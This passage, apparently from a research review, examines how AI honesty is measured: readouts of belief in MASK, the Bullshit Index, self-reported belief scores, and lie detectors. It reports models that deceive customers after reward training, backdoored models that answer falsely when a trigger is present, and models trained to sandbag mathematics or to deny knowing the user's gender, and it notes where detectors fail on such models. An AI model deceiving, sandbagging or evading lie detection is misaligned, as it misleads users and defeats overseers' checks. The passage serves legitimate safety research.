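| Written answer, asked three times | Canberra each time | Canberra | Lie |
| First-token probability | Sydney 0.625, Canberra 0.375 | Sydney | Honest mistake |
| First-token probability, counted only above 0.80 | Neither option qualifies | None | No lie recorded |
| Letter probability after supplying "The answer is" | Canberra 0.97 | Canberra | Lie |

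The written answer is the better readout here, because the letter probabilities describe only the 8% of replies that open with a letter.

When a proposition has two possible answers and the model asserts one of them, the statement must match one readout and contradict the other if the readouts disagree. Switching readouts then changes the verdict from honest to lying, or the reverse, so the share of verdicts that change equals the mismatch rate between the readouts. With more than two possible answers, a statement can contradict both readouts and count as a lie whichever one the test uses.

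The overall lie rate can hide these changes. Suppose a test of 100 such statements finds 40 lies using written answers, and option probabilities give a different belief for ten of the statements. If six lies become honest statements and four honest statements become lies, ten verdicts change but the total only falls to 38. Even that two-point change is larger than the gap between some models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, whose MASK scores differ by 1.6 points. No one appears to have rerun MASK with option probabilities, so the size of the effect on real models is unknown.

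### The Bullshit Index

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, use probabilities to fix the belief, and measure something other than lying. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. To measure this in a language model, the researchers take two values for each statement: p, the probability the model gives to its being true, and y, which is 1 if the model claims that it is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. The index is one minus the absolute correlation between them:

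BI = 1 − |r|

r = (mean p where y = 1 − mean p where y = 0) ÷ σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here σ is the standard deviation of p, and q is the share of statements the model claims are true. An index near 0 means the model's claims closely follow its beliefs, and an index near 1 means the two are unrelated.

Suppose three models sell the same vacuum cleaner and have the same beliefs about it, but make different claims. (The example is invented.)

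| Statement | p | Sincere model | Consistent liar | Indifferent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has a HEPA filter | 0.9 | Yes | No | Yes |
| It is bagless | 0.8 | Yes | No | No |
| It runs quietly | 0.3 | No | Yes | No |
| It weighs under 3 kg | 0.2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Correlation r** | | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| **Bullshit Index** | | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

For the sincere model, p averages 0.85 on the statements it affirms and 0.25 on those it denies. The standard deviation is 0.304 and q is 0.5, so r is 0.60 ÷ 0.304 × 0.5, or 0.99.

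The consistent liar gets the same low index because it always claims the opposite of what it believes, so its claims depend on its beliefs just as closely. Liang and colleagues therefore use the sign of r to separate sincerity from lying. The index alone can't serve as an honesty score, since a test like MASK would count all four of the liar's claims as lies.

Even when the correlation is positive, a low index doesn't guarantee that a model believes what it says. If the four values of p were 0.40, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05, the sincere model's claims would still give a correlation of 0.99, although it would be affirming two features that it considered unlikely. Correlation measures whether the model affirms the likelier statements, not whether it considers them likely enough to assert. The index is also undefined for a model that says yes to everything, because its claims don't vary. It therefore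 can't score a seller who promises every feature, who is a good example of what Frankfurt had in mind.

#### How the test measures belief

In the shopping scenarios, the researchers ask the model for its "belief" about whether a product has a feature and tell it to reply with only 1 for yes or 2 for no. They take p from the probabilities of the first token. In a second set of scenarios, they ask whether the model believes a statement and request a one-word answer, "Yes" or "No".

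This is first-token probability, which often disagreed with the written answers of small Llama 2 models. Liang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Llama-3-8B. Their belief question is easier because the prompt includes the product's features. They acknowledge, though, that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

The answer choices create another problem. Some product descriptions don't specify whether the product has the feature the customer wants. The researchers can classify the assistant's claim as "unspecified" or "uncertain", but the belief question allows only yes or no. A model that correctly recognizes that the information is missing can express this only by dividing its probability between yes and no.

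#### Before and after training on human feedback

Liang and colleagues compared models before and after training that rewarded replies for immediate user satisfaction. The index rose from 0.379 to 0.665. When a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, Llama-3-8B claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before the training and 67.9% afterwards. When the description left the feature unspecified, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

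The change in the index could come partly from the readout, because random error in p weakens its correlation with the claims and tuning can distort token probabilities. In absolute terms, the correlation fell from 0.621 to 0.335. If p contained no error before training, error would have to account for about 71% of its variance afterwards to explain the whole fall. That would be a lot of error for a yes-or-no question about text in the prompt, but the failures of first-token scoring make it hard to rule out.

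The association between the product information and the model's claims, which is measured without p, fell from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is good evidence that the training made the claims less responsive to the facts. The probabilities are needed only to conclude further that the model still knew the facts and stopped reporting them.

The index is harder to interpret for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, which scored 0.952 and 0.987 on a set of advice and sales scenarios. The researchers used only scenarios whose prompts stated a drawback, such as a fund's high risks, and measured whether the model believed and disclosed it. A model that had understood its prompt would believe nearly all of these statements. With so little variation in p, the correlation could be close to zero however often the model disclosed the drawbacks. The reported results also contain an error, pairing a correlation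 of −0.48 for GPT-4o-mini with an index of 0.952 when the formula gives 0.52.

### Several readouts of the same responses

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) compared several readouts on the same responses. The main models were Qwen3-32B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-20B. The prompts were 100 ethical dilemmas, 334 items from MASK, and 300 scenarios from DeceptionBench, which puts models under conflicting pressures.

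The model ended each response with two self-assessments on ten-step scales. These were its stated belief (how likely its answer was to be correct) and its commitment (how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged). The researchers converted the steps to numbers from 0.05 to 0.95. They also measured P(True) and the average probability of all the tokens in the response.

They then tested how well each measure separated deceptive responses from others when the prompt hadn't asked for a false answer. For Qwen, low stated belief had an AUROC of 0.884 on DeceptionBench and 0.864 on MASK, compared with 0.732 and 0.723 for low commitment. For GLM, stated belief scored 0.716 and 0.825. P(True) came close to stated belief only on Qwen's MASK responses, at 0.856. Token probability was also weaker than stated belief for both models.

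The exception was GPT-OSS on DeceptionBench, where token probability did better than stated belief. That result rests on only 33 deceptive responses. The researchers couldn't measure P(True) for this model because its chat format didn't allow the "True" or "False" completion they needed.

#### Who decides what is deceptive

The AUROC figures depend on labels from a monitor, GPT-5-nano. Asad and colleagues remove the two self-assessments from each response before the monitor sees it. The monitor then reads the question, the model's reasoning, its answer and the correct answer, and flags attempts to mislead. Its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels, with an F1 score of 0.916 for deceptive responses, where 1 is perfect.

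MASK uses the readout to decide whether a statement is a lie. Here, the monitor labels the lies first, and the researchers then test which readout agrees with those labels. On the MASK items with a neutral prompt, the monitor flagged 27% of Qwen's responses, 22% of GLM's and 8% of GPT-OSS's. These rates can't be compared with MASK's P(Lie).

The monitor and the stated belief also aren't independent. If a model writes in its reasoning that an answer is false but useful, the monitor reads that text, and the model also has it in context when it states its belief. Part of the high AUROC may come from this shared evidence. The stated figure would still help a tester who can't see the reasoning, but the AUROC would be weaker confirmation that the figure measures what the model believes.

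The comparison with P(True) changes the context as well as the readout. The model states its belief in the original response, while the researchers measure P(True) in a fresh conversation that contains only the question and the answer. When they also asked for a stated belief in a fresh conversation, under the neutral prompt, it averaged between 0.16 and 0.56 for deceptive answers from Qwen and GLM and between 0.77 and 0.81 for other answers. The gap between deceptive and other answers therefore remained after the change of context, but losing the original reasoning could still explain some of P(True)'s disadvantage.

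The poor result for token probability is even weaker evidence about option probabilities. The average covers the model's reasoning, answer and self-assessments, so it mostly measures how predictable the wording is, and a model could lie in very predictable words.

Stated belief changed little when Asad and colleagues used a prompt to try to inflate the models' certainty. In one condition, they told the models to give a false answer that seemed honest. In another, they also told the models to report the highest confidence they could justify. On the ethical dilemmas, this extra instruction raised Qwen's average commitment to its deceptive answers from 0.438 to 0.850, but its stated belief went from 0.073 to 0.054.

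#### Backdoored models

Stated belief failed on some models with a backdoor, which is a trained behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Other researchers had trained these models to answer yes-or-no questions falsely when the user's message contained, for example, a female name. Asad and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and trigger and kept the six that behaved as intended. With the female-name trigger, false answers had an average stated belief of 0.844 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.866 for Qwen2.5-72B. For the Qwen model, stated belief, commitment and token probability all separated false answers from correct ones about as well as chance, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56.

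Asad and colleagues say that these models behave as though they believe the false answers. But the trigger was still in the conversation when the models stated their belief. Without the trigger, the selected models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly. A test that put the neutral question in a separate conversation, as MASK does, would usually record the true answer as the belief and count the triggered answer as a lie. Putting the question within the same response gives the opposite result, although both tests infer the belief from generated text.

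Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model knows it is lying in that context. They point out that some earlier work required only that the model hold the contradictory belief in some context. Under the stricter definition, a correct answer in another conversation isn't enough to show that the backdoored model lied. It does show that the model can still answer correctly, which would matter to anyone deciding whether to trust it.

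### Verifying belief in models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models whose beliefs they could check, starting from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Some treat the user as female but deny knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately do badly on mathematics questions written in English and deny it when asked.

MASK's method would have trouble with the first kind. If a tester asks neutrally whether the user is male or female, the model writes that it has no information, which is the statement suspected of being a lie. The judge would then record either a "belief" that matches the statement or no belief, and the test would not find a lie in either case.

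Cooney and colleagues instead looked for the belief in the models' reasoning, and discarded any response whose reasoning didn't clearly show it. One response they kept includes reasoning that the user is female and that the model should deny knowing this. But they had trained the models on reasoning of this kind, so the models might have learned to write it without using it.

They therefore applied the behavioural view, giving some of the models new tasks in which the belief would affect the answer. One task was translating a first-person account of a trip to a bakery into French, where "I went" and "pleased" take different forms for a woman ("allée", "contente") and a man. In 78% of cases on tasks like this, the Qwen 3.6 models acted on the gender they had been trained to assume, and the Qwen 3.5 models did so in 60%. On 94% of new problems, the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming.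 Models that held the belief would not necessarily reach 100%, because they could often give an acceptable answer without using it.

#### A lie detector that uses probabilities

One of the lie detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested uses token probabilities. After the model makes a statement, the tester asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and records log P(yes) − log P(no) for each. A classifier trained on honest answers and prompted lies then uses the 50 numbers to predict whether the statement was a lie. The method measures whether lying changes the model's other answers, without measuring its belief about the disputed claim.

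Cooney and colleagues score detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest statements it clears. Guessing scores 0.50. This detector's median score was 0.85 on prompted lies but 0.50 on the models trained to lie. Its AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.62, so its scores still separated lies from honest statements slightly better than chance, but the cut-off for calling a statement a lie no longer worked.

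Training may not be the main reason for the fall. The detector also did little better than chance when the researchers used a prompt instead of training to make a model keep the user's gender secret, so it may fail on this type of lie. A probe that reads the network's activations as the model answers "did you lie?" gives stronger evidence that training has an effect. It scored 0.85 on the prompted version of the gender secret, but its median on the trained models was 0.65.

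A judge that read the models' reasoning did best on the trained models, at 0.82. This figure is probably too high, because Cooney and colleagues kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning. They describe the problem as circular, because researchers have to establish what a model believes to prove that it is lying, and the method they use is already a kind of lie detector. Their test set can't show how well any detector works on lies that leave no sign in the reasoning.

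### Whether probabilities expose what the text hides

If training has taught a model a false answer, there is little reason to expect its probabilities to show the true one. Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital initially gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.95 and "Sydney" 0.05. A developer then trains it on replies that name Sydney, after which the probabilities might be 0.98 for "Sydney" and 0.02 for "Canberra". The developer can't train the text to be false and leave the probabilities truthful, because the model's text is drawn from those probabilities. A tester would get Sydney from either readout.

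The probabilities show the remaining 0.02, which greedy decoding would hide and 100 random samples would miss 13% of the time. But a sincere model that was slightly unsure of the capital could produce the same probabilities. To treat the 0.02 as a sign of a hidden belief, the tester would need other evidence, such as the model's probabilities before training or its answers to related questions.

The shopping experiment shows the value of measuring belief with a separate question, but it doesn't show that probabilities reveal more than a written answer to that question. The models were trained with rewards for their replies to customers. Afterward, they often told customers that a product had a feature while giving "yes" a low probability on the belief question. A written answer to the belief question would have come from the same distribution as that probability. In the four comparisons that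 Asad and colleagues made on Qwen and GLM, P(True) never did better than stated belief.

What a model was trained on may affect which of its answers stay truthful. Asad and colleagues also trained Qwen on nearly 22,000 examples that favoured the unethical choice in a dilemma, without teaching it false facts. Qwen's commitment to deceptive answers rose by about 0.10 on DeceptionBench and MASK under the neutral prompt, while its stated belief stayed nearly the same. The backdoor training, which taught false answers to factual questions, produced high stated belief in some models. The two experiments used different models and data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

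If the training also covers the tester's belief question, as it did for the models that deny knowing the user's gender, neither the token probabilities nor the written answer to that question is likely to reveal the belief. The translation task avoided the denial because it relied on the belief without asking about it.

Probabilities might reveal more than the written answer on tasks like that. Neither study tested this directly, because the 50-question detector uses unrelated questions and the token average covers the whole response. A researcher could compare the probabilities of "allée" and "allé" in the French translation before and after training. If the probability of "allée" rose from 0.05 to 0.40, the model would still write "allé" under greedy decoding. Its written translation would show no sign of the belief, but the probabilities would show that training had changed how it treats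 the user.
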